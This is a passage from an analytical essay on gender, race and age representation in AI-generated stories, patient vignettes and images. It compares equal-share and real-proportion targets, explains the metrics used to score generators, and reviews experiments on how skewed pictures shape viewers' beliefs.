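For a nurse, *b* can come from a workforce survey. A bear that talks and goes shopping belongs to no real population, so someone has to choose one for comparison. Real bears are about half male and half female, so using them would make demographic fidelity call for the same split as equal representation. But the sex ratio of real bears has little to do with a fictional character that behaves like a person.

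Published books are another possible reference population, and matching them would make about two-thirds of the animals male. Matching the survey would make three-quarters male, if neutral characters are excluded. Both figures reflect what earlier writers imagined, so a model that matched them would be faithful to a convention. Chen and colleagues treat human ratings of occupations as a measure of stereotype, and it would be odd to treat similar evidence about bears as a measure of reality. Equal representation needs no reference population, but the target depends on whether "no gender" counts as a category. If it does, the equal share for female animals is a third instead of a half.

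### Patients in medical cases

Patient demographics have real base rates, and mistakes about them can matter in practice. Medical teachers train students with vignettes, short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, history and background. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 vignettes for each of 18 diseases, using ten differently worded prompts. The prompts asked for the patient's demographics but didn't specify them. The researchers then compared the patients' demographics with US rates from published studies.

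GPT-4 exaggerated real demographic differences in disease rates. Of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 97% were Black and 81% were Black women. Both groups face a higher risk, but not to that extent. In vignettes that specified gender, women were 97% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis, both of which are more common in women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates, GPT-4 wrote about men much more often. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally underrepresented, except in vignettes about hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were overrepresented. Prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, were the only conditions for which the gender split did not differ significantly from US rates.

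Zack and colleagues warn that such cases could lead clinicians to overestimate the risk of sarcoidosis for Black women and underestimate it for everyone else. No single vignette would look wrong to a teacher. They did not test students, but they found that GPT-4's diagnoses varied with the patient's demographics. In a case of sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of both Hispanic and Asian men. In the remaining cases, it ranked gonorrhea of the throat first.

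Equal representation would be a poor remedy, since it would make half of all generated prostate cancer patients women. General instructions didn't work either. When instructed to avoid bias, GPT-4 over-represented women and Black patients for every disease. Instructing it to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference.

The problem persists in later models. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, using OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers used 36,000 vignettes covering the same 18 diseases and counted a gap of more than 20 percentage points from US rates as a significant misrepresentation.

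| Model | Median excess of Black patients | Diseases with a large gap for race | Diseases with a large gap for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 points | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Women were underrepresented in the new vignettes, by a median of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1. Stories about jobs show the reverse pattern. The comparison with GPT-4 is inexact because its figures come from the older study, but the new prompts specified a US population, which should have brought the results closer to US rates.

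Docking and colleagues suggest that the models describe a typical patient each time instead of sampling from the range of patients. If 60% of the people with a disease are women, the most typical patient is a woman, and a thousand separate requests for one patient could produce a thousand women. They read the intermediate steps for 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes and found phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no rates. The sample is small, and the idea does not explain why most of GPT-4's COVID-19 patients were men.

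### What may cause the overshoot

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women in occupational stories to post-training, in which developers use example answers and human ratings to tune a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They point to GPT-2 XL, a model from before such tuning was common, whose stories had male main characters 82% of the time. But GPT-2 XL is much smaller than GPT-4o and learned from different text, so these or other differences could also explain the result.

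A general push toward women would not fit the animal stories. GPT-4o, which was in both studies, had a male share 19 points below the labor data in Chen and colleagues' test, yet only 2.8% of its animals were female. Finkley and colleagues had expected something like this because they assumed that developers had adjusted their models for stories about human occupations but not for talking animals. They also suspect that developers use neutral wording as a guardrail against bias. Walsh told UW News that this was a hypothesis and that outsiders "can only poke at" such models, and both ideas remain conjecture.

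The models' own explanations do not settle what shaped the stories either. When Dimgba and colleagues asked for explanations, Llama 3.1 produced one about possibly correcting a historical imbalance, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one about Western media and literature. These answers are also generated text and may have no connection with the actual cause. A better test would run the same prompts on one model before and after each stage of post-training, but none of these studies did that.

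## How is equal representation measured, and what speaks for it?

Under equal representation, the target share for each of *k* groups is 1/*k*. Researchers measure a generator's distance from that target in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two generators scores worse.

### Four scores and a tolerance

IRIS, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses *representation disparity*, which adds up the differences between the shares of every pair of groups:

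*D* = Σ |*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ| / (*k* − 1).

Dividing by *k* − 1 keeps *D* between 0 (perfect balance) and 1 (only one group appears). With two genders, *D* is the gap between their shares.

*Fairness discrepancy* is the straight-line distance between the generated shares and a set of target shares *t*:

*F* = √( Σ (*q*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)² ).

Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, proposed the fairness discrepancy, *F*, for comparing a generator with a reference dataset, which did not have to be balanced. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) instead sets the target for each of *k* groups to 1/*k*, so fairness discrepancies in two papers can measure different things. With equal targets, *F* ranges from 0 for a balanced generator to a maximum of √(1 − 1/*k*), which is 0.71 for two groups and 0.93 for seven. This makes gender scores based on two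 groups hard to compare with race scores based on seven.

*Normalized Shannon entropy* measures how hard it is to predict the group of the next figure:

*H* = −( Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ ) / log *k*.

It runs the other way, from 0 when only one group appears to 1 when all groups are equally frequent.

With two groups, these three scores always rank generators in the same order, but with three groups the rankings can differ. Suppose one generator shows two skin-tone groups half the time each and never shows the third. Another shows one group two-thirds of the time and the other two a sixth of the time each. *D* is 0.5 and *F* is 0.41 for both, but *H* is 0.63 for the first and 0.79 for the second, because entropy falls more steeply when a group disappears. This is a reason to prefer entropy when the main concern is omission.

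OpenAI reports entropy together with a fourth score, the share of prompts with *mixed outputs*. It generates 20 pictures for each prompt and counts the prompts for which the pictures show more than one gender, race or skin tone. For a single prompt, the chance of a mixed set is

*M* = 1 − Σ (*q*ᵢ)²⁰,

where the sum is the chance that all 20 pictures show the same group. This score is crude, since one woman among 20 people counts as much as ten. It also depends heavily on the number of pictures. A prompt that produces men 97% of the time gives a mixed set in 14% of sets of five, 46% of sets of 20 and 95% of sets of 100. It is a test of whether a second group turns up at all.

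None of these scores has a set threshold for passing. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) based a threshold on the four-fifths rule, which treats two groups as substantially different when one count is less than four-fifths of the other. The paper lets each group's share differ from its target by up to 20% of that target, so the accepted range is 40% to 60% for each of two genders and 16% to 24% for each of five skin-tone groups. This is looser than the four-fifths rule, which a 40/60 split would fail because 40 is only two-thirds of 60.

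Jin and colleagues also apply a limit of 0.2 to an overall bias score, which adds up the deviations and divides by the largest possible total. This test is less strict. With five skin-tone groups, a generator could pass with one group at only 5% of the pictures if the other four shared the rest evenly. Even so, none of the nine image models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored below 0.2 on either gender or skin tone. DALL·E 3 had the best gender score, 0.36, which is as skewed as a 68 to 32 split. OpenAI's own count of the same model, using different prompts, was much more uneven, at 86 to 14.

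### A worked example from OpenAI's figures

Of the individuals drawn by 4o image generation, pooled across prompts, 79% are men and 21% are women. This split gives a disparity of 0.58, a discrepancy of 0.41 and an entropy of about 0.74. If every prompt had this split, 99% of prompts would produce a set of 20 images that includes both men and women.

OpenAI reported an entropy of 0.27 and mixed outputs for 46% of prompts. The first gap probably arises because OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. If every prompt counts equally, this average cannot exceed the entropy of the pool, and it matches the pool only when all prompts have the same split. Small samples also lower an entropy estimate, but only by about 0.04 with 20 pictures and a 79 to 21 split. The individual prompts must therefore be far more one-sided than the pool.

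The mixed-output figure supports the same conclusion, since 54% of the prompts produced 20 people of one gender. A prompt that yields one gender 97% of the time gives a set of 20 that includes both genders about 46% of the time, which matches the reported figure. If 81% of the prompts produced men at that rate and the other 19% produced women at that rate, 79% of all the people generated would be men.

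That picture is a little too simple, because it would give an entropy of 0.19. Both reported figures match if 51% of the prompts always produce one gender and the other 49% each produce an 87 to 13 split. Other combinations also fit, and OpenAI's figures aren't enough to determine which is correct. But someone who repeatedly types the same prompt should expect much less variety than "79% men" suggests.

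The same comparison works for race and skin tone, assuming that OpenAI scaled entropy by the number of categories, as its description implies.

| Attribute | Categories | Entropy of pooled shares | Reported entropy | Prompts with mixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 46% |
| Skin tone | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 96% |
| Race | 7 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 85% |

Reported entropy is about a third of the pooled value for gender, three-quarters for skin tone and two-thirds for race. Gender therefore depends strongly on the prompt, with some prompts nearly always producing men and others women. The lean toward white, light-skinned people is more uniform across prompts. A developer would need to correct gender separately for each prompt, whereas one general adjustment might do more for race. For groups of people, reported gender entropy was 0.95 and every prompt gave mixed outputs, so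 the gender problem is mostly confined to pictures of one person.

OpenAI says its data do not suggest a single "correct" balance of gender or race, but it treats higher entropy as better and calls it a key measure of progress on gender. Entropy is highest when all shares are equal, so a developer that tries to raise it is working toward equal representation, whether or not it endorses that standard.

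### The number of categories sets the target

Under equal representation, the target share for each racial group depends on how the categories are drawn. OpenAI counts East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian people as three of its seven groups, so equal shares would make 43% of the people depicted Asian. Merging the three into one category would leave five groups, lowering the Asian target to 20% and raising the target for white people from 14% to 20%.

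IRIS and INFELM both measure skin tone with the Monk scale, which has ten steps from lightest to darkest. In IRIS, Zhao and colleagues group the steps into light (1–3), middle (4–7) and dark (8–10), while in INFELM, Jin and colleagues group them into five pairs. A generator that showed each of the ten tones 10% of the time would be perfectly balanced in INFELM, but in IRIS its shares would be 30%, 40% and 30%, for a disparity of 0.1.

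Combining attributes quickly increases the number of groups. IRIS has two genders, three age bands and three skin-tone groups, so an equal share is one-sixth for each combination of gender and age, and one-eighteenth (5.6%) for each combination of all three. Zhao and colleagues calculate seven disparity scores for generated pictures: one for each attribute, one for each pair and one for all three together.

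These extra scores can reveal a skew that the simpler ones miss. Suppose a generator produces equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older people, but the young are all women, the older are all men, and the middle-aged are evenly split. Disparity is 0 for gender and 0 for age, but 0.53 for the two together, because young men and older women never appear. An auditor needs more pictures as the number of groups grows, though. With 18 groups, an equal share of a batch of 100 is five or six people, and chance alone will often halve or double that.

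### The case for equal shares

Much technical work offers methods for reaching a target distribution without arguing for a particular target. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) steers a whole batch of images toward whatever proportions the user supplies, including equal shares. *FairGen* (2025) also accepts any target and treats what counts as a fair distribution as dependent on the use case.

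The most developed argument for equal representation is that pictures can influence the people who see them. If an image generator nearly always shows engineers as men, viewers may come to think of engineering as men's work, and some may rule it out for themselves. The argument draws on *cultivation theory*, the idea from television research that what people repeatedly see in the media shapes their beliefs about reality. Several experiments have tested the first step, whether the pictures change viewers' beliefs.

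Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, studied web image search, before modern image generators existed. They asked people in the United States to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they showed the same people a page of search results for the occupation, with the number of women manipulated, and asked again. In percentage points, the second estimate was on average

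7.4 + 0.07 × (women in the pictures) + 0.80 × (first estimate).

Kay and colleagues describe this as a shift of about 7%, but estimates would rise by seven points only if the results went from no women to all women. Going from 10% women to 50% would raise them by 2.8 points. The effect was statistically reliable, but it came from a single page that people had just seen, and nobody checked how long it lasted.

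The effect may have been small because people already know roughly who does most ordinary jobs. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) used jobs that few Americans have heard of, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Each of the 130 participants saw some jobs illustrated with 90% men and others with equal numbers of men and women. Beforehand, most thought a member of each profession was more likely to be a man. Afterward, 58% of answers named a woman for jobs with balanced pictures, compared with 31% for jobs with mostly male ones. When participants then chose between a male and a female applicant, balanced pictures raised the chance of choosing the woman by about 24 percentage points.

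The mostly male pictures did not significantly change the original belief. Most of the difference came from the balanced set, which suggests that a male default maintains an existing stereotype and that an even split can weaken it. But the images could also shift beliefs too far. In a second experiment with 137 people, a set of pictures with 70% women moved answers toward women by about 32 points, while a set with 90% men moved them toward men by about 11.

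Vlasceanu and Amodio argue that these results are part of a cycle in which unequal societies produce skewed pictures, which then lead people to make unequal choices. In searches from 37 countries, Google Images showed more men for the word "person" where gender inequality was greater, and a repeat in 52 countries gave the same pattern. The experiments support the claim that skewed pictures affect people's choices, but the evidence that inequality produces skewed pictures is correlational.

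In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had Stable Diffusion draw financial managers. White men made up 85% of the results, although men of all races hold 44.3% of such jobs in the United States. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly looked at six real faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

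The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate (*d* = 0.46, or a little under half a standard deviation). Glickman and Sharot replicated the result but do not know how long the effect lasts. No group saw balanced pictures, so the experiment is evidence that a skewed default does harm, but it did not test whether equal shares would undo that harm.

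*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports a more direct test of equal representation. In one survey experiment, some participants saw only men, generated by the 2023 model SDXL, and others saw equal numbers of men and women, generated by an altered version of SDXL. In another, some saw only white people and others saw one person from each of six races. Two more experiments varied how much Middle Eastern people of the same gender looked alike, for example whether every man had a beard. In all four experiments, participants who saw the more varied pictures gave less biased answers than those who saw no generated pictures.

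Pictures may also matter more than text. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), people who looked up occupations through images reported gender associations 0.06 stronger on the rating scale than people who used text, who did not differ from a control group. The gap was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after images, where negative numbers lean female. The images people found were more gendered than the text, so the comparison does not show that equally gendered text would have less effect. None of these experiments used generated stories, and it is unknown whether the surplus of women in stories about lawyers and engineers affects readers.

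Together, the experiments make it likely that skewed pictures influence beliefs, at least briefly, and most where people know little. This is mainly an argument against exaggerating stereotypes, and it supports equal representation less directly. Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers showed a far larger share of men than the profession has, but a generator that matched real proportions would have fixed that too. Anyone who prefers equal shares to accurate ones also has to think it good for people to imagine engineering as more evenly split than it is.

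Friedrich and colleagues suggest that showing more women in jobs dominated by men, and more men in jobs dominated by women, could encourage young people to follow their interests despite existing biases. On this view, pictures are a means of changing society, so their proportions should depend on what brings about that change. Friedrich and colleagues also argue on this basis for temporarily showing a group more often than an equal share. If viewers start with a strong stereotype, a balanced set may not be enough to offset it.

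How much over-representation would add is uncertain. By Kay and colleagues' equation, a page showing only women would raise estimates by just 3.5 points more than a balanced page. The effect might accumulate with repeated exposure, as cultivation theory predicts, but their experiment did not test this. Friedrich and colleagues do not endorse any particular proportion and warn that their tool could also make a generator less diverse.

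### Objections to equal shares

One objection is that equal shares give viewers a false impression when, for example, women are 10% of the workers in an occupation but 50% of the people pictured. Kay and colleagues' results give this some support. Participants' first estimates were quite accurate, with real proportions explaining about 72% of the variation, so balanced pictures would often make those estimates less accurate.

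Defenders of equal representation cannot rely much on the common-sense reply that nobody treats a picture of a doctor as a statistic. Their main argument is that pictures change what people believe about the world, which implies that an equal default can mislead viewers, as a male default can.

A better reply is that the harm from a false impression depends on its size and on what the picture is for. For a familiar job in which 10% of workers are women, balanced pictures would raise people's estimates of women's share by about three percentage points compared with accurate ones. That error seems minor in fiction, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that equality might take priority in children's book illustration. They would put real proportions first in market research that simulates real consumers.

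Equal shares also need not apply to every prompt. A request for "the founding fathers" does not state race or gender, but it refers to particular people. OpenAI expects no demographic mix in the outputs for such prompts, so the expected entropy is 0. The objection is therefore strongest when a prompt doesn't refer to particular people but the user wants to know what a profession looks like.

The other main objection is that the categories are arbitrary, which makes the target arbitrary too. Every standard needs categories, as defenders can point out, but equal representation depends on them more. When an auditor merges three Asian groups into one, demographic fidelity requires the same total share as before, because the new group's base rate is the sum of the old ones. Under equal representation, the total share falls from 43% to 20%, as in the example above.

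Defenders can also choose categories for a stated reason, such as a history of exclusion, and report results for several groupings. Others can then criticize the choice, though it is still not neutral. This approach works best for gender, where most audits use the same two categories. Even so, a target of 50% women and 50% men leaves no share for anyone else. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this limit and found that instructions to depict non-binary people gave unreliable results.

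Equal shares are hardest to defend for age, because they could make a third of all depicted doctors 19 or younger. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) balanced gender and race in a diffusion model but set age to 75% young and 25% old.

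## How is fidelity to real proportions measured, and what speaks for it?

Demographic fidelity requires a group's share of generated outputs, *q*, to equal its base rate, *b*. The difference between the two is easy to calculate, but *b* is harder to determine because a prompt such as "a doctor" names no country or year. Auditors who choose different populations can reach opposite conclusions about the same pictures.

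### Three measures of distance

The simplest measure is the gap, *q* − *b*, which is a group's share of the generated pictures minus its real share. Women are 43.6% of US doctors, so a generator that shows women in 10% of its pictures of doctors has a gap of −33.6 percentage points. A negative gap means the group is underrepresented, and a positive gap means it is overrepresented. But each group has its own gap, and gaps of the same size can differ in importance. A drop from 10% to 0% removes a group from the pictures entirely, while a drop from 50% to 40% does not.

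*Jensen-Shannon divergence* combines all the groups into one number and counts the disappearance as the worse error. It compares both sets of shares with their average, *m*ᵢ = (*q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)/2:

*JSD* = ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *b*ᵢ log₂(*b*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

For the doctors, the average shares are 26.8% women and 73.2% men. The first sum is 0.126 and the second is 0.094, so *JSD*, their average, is 0.11. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no group in common. With natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.69, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. A fall in a group's share from 50% to 40% scores 0.007, while a fall from 10% to 0% scores 0.052, about seven times as much.

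The divergence has no sign, so it cannot show whether a generator draws too many women or too few. Its values can also look small when the error is large, as with a generator that scores only 0.11 but shows women at less than a quarter of their real share.

With both measures, someone must decide in advance which groups to compare. *Multi-group proportional representation*, or MPR, instead searches many combinations of attributes for the worst mismatch. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted it from research on image retrieval:

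*MPR* = max over *c* of | average of *c* in the pictures − average of *c* in the reference population |.

In the version they mostly use, each *c* is a rule that assigns a person +1 or −1 based on a few yes-or-no questions, such as "female?" or "over 60?". MPR is the largest difference that any of these rules produces between the pictures and the reference population, and it ranges from 0 to 2. If gender is the only question, the doctors score 0.67, twice their gap.

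Jung and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, on jobs such as chef and nurse. Fair Diffusion, set to correct gender alone, cut the average gender score from 1.18 to 0.27. When its rules could also cover age and race, the score fell only from 1.89 to 1.32.

Because MPR reports the largest of many differences, chance alone raises it. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes can produce over seven billion groups, more than anyone could sample, and suggest simpler rules in such cases. Despite its name, MPR measures fidelity only when the reference population is a real one. Most of their tests used a dataset balanced by age, gender and race, so they tested equal representation.

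### The right order with the wrong proportions

In an early study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared generated images with US labor statistics. They used DALL·E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion to generate images of people in 43 occupations, which crowd workers then labeled. The share of women was within five percentage points of the real share in only eight occupations for DALL·E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. Yet across occupations, the correlations between generated and real shares were 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

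The test was strict, because with 50 pictures per occupation, a generator whose underlying rate matched an evenly split job would still miss the five-point band by chance about half the time. But a faithful generator should have passed in more than half of the 43 occupations, so chance does not explain the result.

A generator's proportions can correlate highly with the real ones and still be far off, because correlation does not change when every difference is stretched by the same factor. Suppose women hold 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of four jobs, and a generator shows 5%, 35%, 65% and 95%. The correlation is exactly 1, but every job looks more lopsided than it is. Similarly, when language models write stories about jobs, they rank occupations by share of women in roughly the right order but write about far too many women.

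Researchers call this exaggeration *amplification*. Seshadri and colleagues measured it against a model's training pictures, whereas audits of fidelity measure it against the workforce. A generator that exactly reproduced the skewed proportions of its training pictures would show no amplification by the first measure but could show a great deal by the second.

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, looked for amplification in 13 commercial image generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4, in July and August 2025. Each model generated one image for each of 75 professions.

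| Professions | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The correlation with US labor data was 0.87, the same as for Stable Diffusion in 2023. Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes, but the table supports that only for male-dominated professions. In female-dominated ones, the images show slightly more men than the workforce has, so if anything the models reduced the real imbalance. This difference could be due to chance, and the paper's text describes it as a shortage of men, which contradicts its own averages. The surplus of men was largest in professions that are close to evenly split, which have little imbalance to amplify. These results fit a general bias toward men better than an amplification of every stereotype.

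Individual models varied widely. Contreras scores each one with

amplification = ((*q* − 0.5)/(*b* − 0.5) − 1) × 100%,

where *q* and *b* are the shares of men, calculated for the male and the female professions and then averaged. Runway's Gen-4 scored +44%, GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4 both scored +26%, and Amazon's Nova Canvas scored −59%. Gen-4 drew men in 96% of the male professions and 4% of the female ones. Over all 75 prompts, men made up 46.7% of its pictures, so a pooled count would have made the model with the most amplification look nearly balanced. Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of the male professions and 38% of the female ones. Contreras ranks it as the fairest of the 13, which is right under equal representation. Under demographic fidelity, it errs in the opposite direction from Gen-4.

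The score is unreliable for professions near an even split. If a profession is 51% male, a generator that showed 60% men would score +900%. The score excludes evenly split professions, where the surplus of men was largest. The figures for individual models are also rough, because they rest on about 25 pictures per type of profession and Contreras asked four language models to look up the labor statistics. His company makes the testing software. The figures may not apply to the newer generators OpenAI has since released.

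Nursing is a clear case of amplification in a mostly female profession. About 89% of US nurses are women, but all six open models tested in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, drew nurses exclusively as women.

Older models sometimes did the reverse. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. Men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures of ten mostly female occupations. The third version, SDXL, showed women as 31% of hair stylists, when the real figure is 92%. Gupta and Brown call *q* − *b* the "amplification gap", but these pictures turned a real female majority into a minority instead of exaggerating it. Averaged over 20 occupations, the share of women was 31 percentage points too low in SDXL and 20 in its successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

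### Which population counts as real

IRIS has two sets of targets, one from US labor statistics and one from the European Union's, and the choice between them affects how models rank. Of ten image generators, LlamaGen had the lowest gender divergence from the US figures but the fourth lowest from the European ones. All ten were closer to the European figures, though geography may not be the reason, because Zhao and colleagues list US targets for 32 occupations and European targets for just 11. They present both sets as illustrations and encourage others to substitute data for their own region.

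Some of the targets match their occupations only loosely. The target for astronauts is the figure for aerospace engineers, and singers and drummers share a single figure for musicians and singers. A few targets look wrong. In the European targets, for example, 21.5% of nurses are 65 or over, an age by which most people have retired.

Labor statistics do not record skin tone, so Zhao and colleagues derived the US targets from race and ethnicity. Non-Hispanic white people count as light-skinned, Black people as dark-skinned, and everyone else, including all Hispanic and Asian people, as medium. By this method, 62.1% of US doctors have light skin, 31.9% medium and 6.0% dark. The European statistics do not include race or ethnicity, so IRIS has no European target for skin tone.

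Deriving the target this way can penalize a faithful generator. A classifier labels the pictures by visible skin tone, and many Black Americans would fall into the medium band of the Monk scale. If a generator drew Black nurses with their real range of skin tones, some would count as medium, and the share labeled dark would fall short of its target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a simplification with inherent limits.

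The statistics on gender are better, but the base rate still depends on what the prompt means. The table adds figures for cleaners and scientists from Gupta and Brown, and for pediatric critical care from *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Choi, Chung and Sun, 2026).

| Prompt | Reference population | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A cleaner | US janitors and building cleaners | 29% |
| A cleaner | US maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% |
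| A cleaner | Both of these | 46% |
| A scientist | US physicists | about 20% |
| A scientist | All US scientists | 48% |
| A scientist | US psychologists | about 75% |
| A doctor | United States | 43.6% |
| A doctor | European Union | 53.2% |
| A pediatric critical care doctor | US specialists | 49.6% |
| A pediatric critical care doctor | US trainees | 65.2% |

The choice among the three figures hardly matters when the error is large. Women made up 8–20% of the cleaners shown by the four Stable Diffusion models, which is too few by any of the three. A generator that showed 46% would be harder to judge, because that matches the average of two jobs but neither job by itself.

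A developer could choose the reference population based on the user's location, so the same prompt would produce different doctors in Boston and Berlin. But location can mislead, since a designer in Berlin may be making a leaflet for a hospital in Boston. Worldwide figures avoid this problem, though they may not match anyone's surroundings. In Contreras's audit, switching from US to worldwide figures cut the measured excess of men in stereotypically male professions from 11.9 points to 8.5 for the same pictures.

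The real proportions also depend on the period a prompt refers to. Jung and colleagues point out that a generator should not be penalized for showing only men when the prompt is for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament. They also asked for a programmer of the ENIAC, a 1940s computer whose programmers were women. Fair Diffusion came close to an even split, with an MPR of 0.03, but scored 0.32 against pictures from a Google search, which mostly showed women. Even present-day figures can differ between papers. Gupta and Brown put women at 34% of US judges and Zhao and colleagues at 40.9%, although both used the same government survey from about the same years.

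In professions whose demographics are changing, how accurate generated pictures are can depend on whether they are compared with people already in the profession or those now entering it. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, compared pictures from DALL·E 2 with US doctors in 19 specialties. Women were under-represented in six specialties compared with practicing doctors, and in twelve compared with doctors in training. Choi, Chung and Sun found that in pictures from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3.0 showed women as 60.3% of pediatric critical care doctors, significantly more than their share of specialists but not significantly different from their share of trainees.

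*Seeing Is Believing?* compared pictures of doctors from two AI tools with recruitment data from the National Health Service in England. Men made up 82% of the specialty doctors in the pictures but 47% of those in the data. If women make up a larger share of recent recruits than of doctors already in post, part of that gap comes from comparing the pictures with recruits instead of with all doctors.

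The age of the people shown affects what gender split counts as accurate. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that 82% of the eye doctors drawn by four generators in 2024 looked younger than 50, while 45% of real ones in Canada were younger than 50. In a profession where women make up a larger share of younger members, a generator that draws mostly young doctors should also draw a larger share of women than the whole workforce has. If it matches the overall gender figure, it shows too few women for the ages it depicts.

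An average across generators can be close to the real proportion even when no single generator is. In the same audit, men made up 69% of the pictures overall, close to their real share of 71–73% in Canada and the United States. But the four generators ranged from 54% men (Adobe's Firefly) to 84% (xAI's Grok-2), and none came within five points of the real share.

### The case for fidelity

Some people want a picture to show them what a profession looks like. Gandhi and colleagues observe that viewers often treat generic AI pictures of clinicians as based on reality, so the pictures can mislead by overstating diversity as well as by repeating a stereotype. They distinguish "descriptive fidelity" from "representational equity" and choose between them according to the picture's use. Workforce figures are the benchmark for a picture of the profession as it is, while something closer to parity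 may suit a message about who is welcome in it. This is sensible, but a prompt that says only "an ophthalmologist" doesn't indicate which use the person has in mind.

The argument for matching real proportions is stronger for training materials, because medical students need to learn how common a disease is in different groups. This applies to pictures of patients as it does to GPT-4's written patient vignettes. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* examined 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases, made by four generators including Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. The pictures did not match the real distribution of sex, age, and race and ethnicity, and showed too many white people and people of normal weight.

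Fidelity also matters when generated people stand in for a real population, as in the market research that Zhao and colleagues mention. Suppose a company wants to know how many US nurses would buy a product, and that 60% of women and 40% of men would. Since 89.1% of US nurses are women, about 58% of all nurses would buy it. A simulated sample with equal numbers of women and men would give 50%. The sample may also need to match more than gender. If older and younger women want different things, it needs the right proportion of each.

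These two uses are a good reason for generators to be able to produce real proportions, but a weaker reason to make them the default, because a teacher or a market researcher usually knows which population they need and can specify it, provided the generator follows the instruction. The default matters most to people who type "a doctor" without thinking about demographics. For them, the main argument for fidelity is that it would remove exaggeration without requiring a developer to decide what society should look like, though the developer would still have to choose which population to match.

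### Objections and replies

Base rates can result from past exclusion. If medical schools turned women away for decades, the workforce still reflects it, and a generator that matches the workforce repeats the pattern in its images. Naik and Nushi caution, about their own comparison with labor statistics, that a model matching those statistics would be no more biased than the world already is, but would not necessarily be fair.

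A defender of fidelity can reply that showing an inequality does not mean approving of it, and that balanced pictures may suggest the problem is solved. This is convincing for an article about women in surgery, but less so for a stock illustration, which comes with no explanation of why nearly everyone in it is a man. The experiments on viewers suggest that people absorb such patterns. Using new entrants as the reference population would bring the pictures a little closer to balance. In US adult critical care, for example, women are 27.3% of specialists and still only 34.7% of trainees.

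A group's base rate is a reasonable basis for guessing about an individual, although some claim it reveals nothing about individuals, but it is a poor basis for depicting a particular person. When someone asks for a picture of "my boss", the generator has no information about that boss. If it always shows the likelier gender, a profession that is 90% male becomes 100% male in its pictures. Fidelity to real proportions rules this out because it applies to the whole set of pictures, one in ten of which must show a woman. But a woman in that profession who asks for one picture of a colleague would still get a man nine times out of ten.

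Fidelity to real proportions is hardest to defend for crime, because a generator that matched arrest or prison statistics would show some ethnic groups as criminals more often than others and reinforce a stigma that innocent members of those groups already face. Open models show a similar skew even without being designed to match such statistics. Jung and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with a balanced population and found large mismatches for "terrorist" and "thug". The attributes that best separated the pictures from the balanced population included Middle Eastern for "terrorist" and Black for "thug".

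One reply is that fidelity does not apply to such prompts, because there is no official count of thugs, and any count of terrorists depends on whom a government calls a terrorist. Arrest figures also depend partly on where the police look for crime, not only on who commits it. This reply covers many cases, but it would not help if the statistics were accurate.

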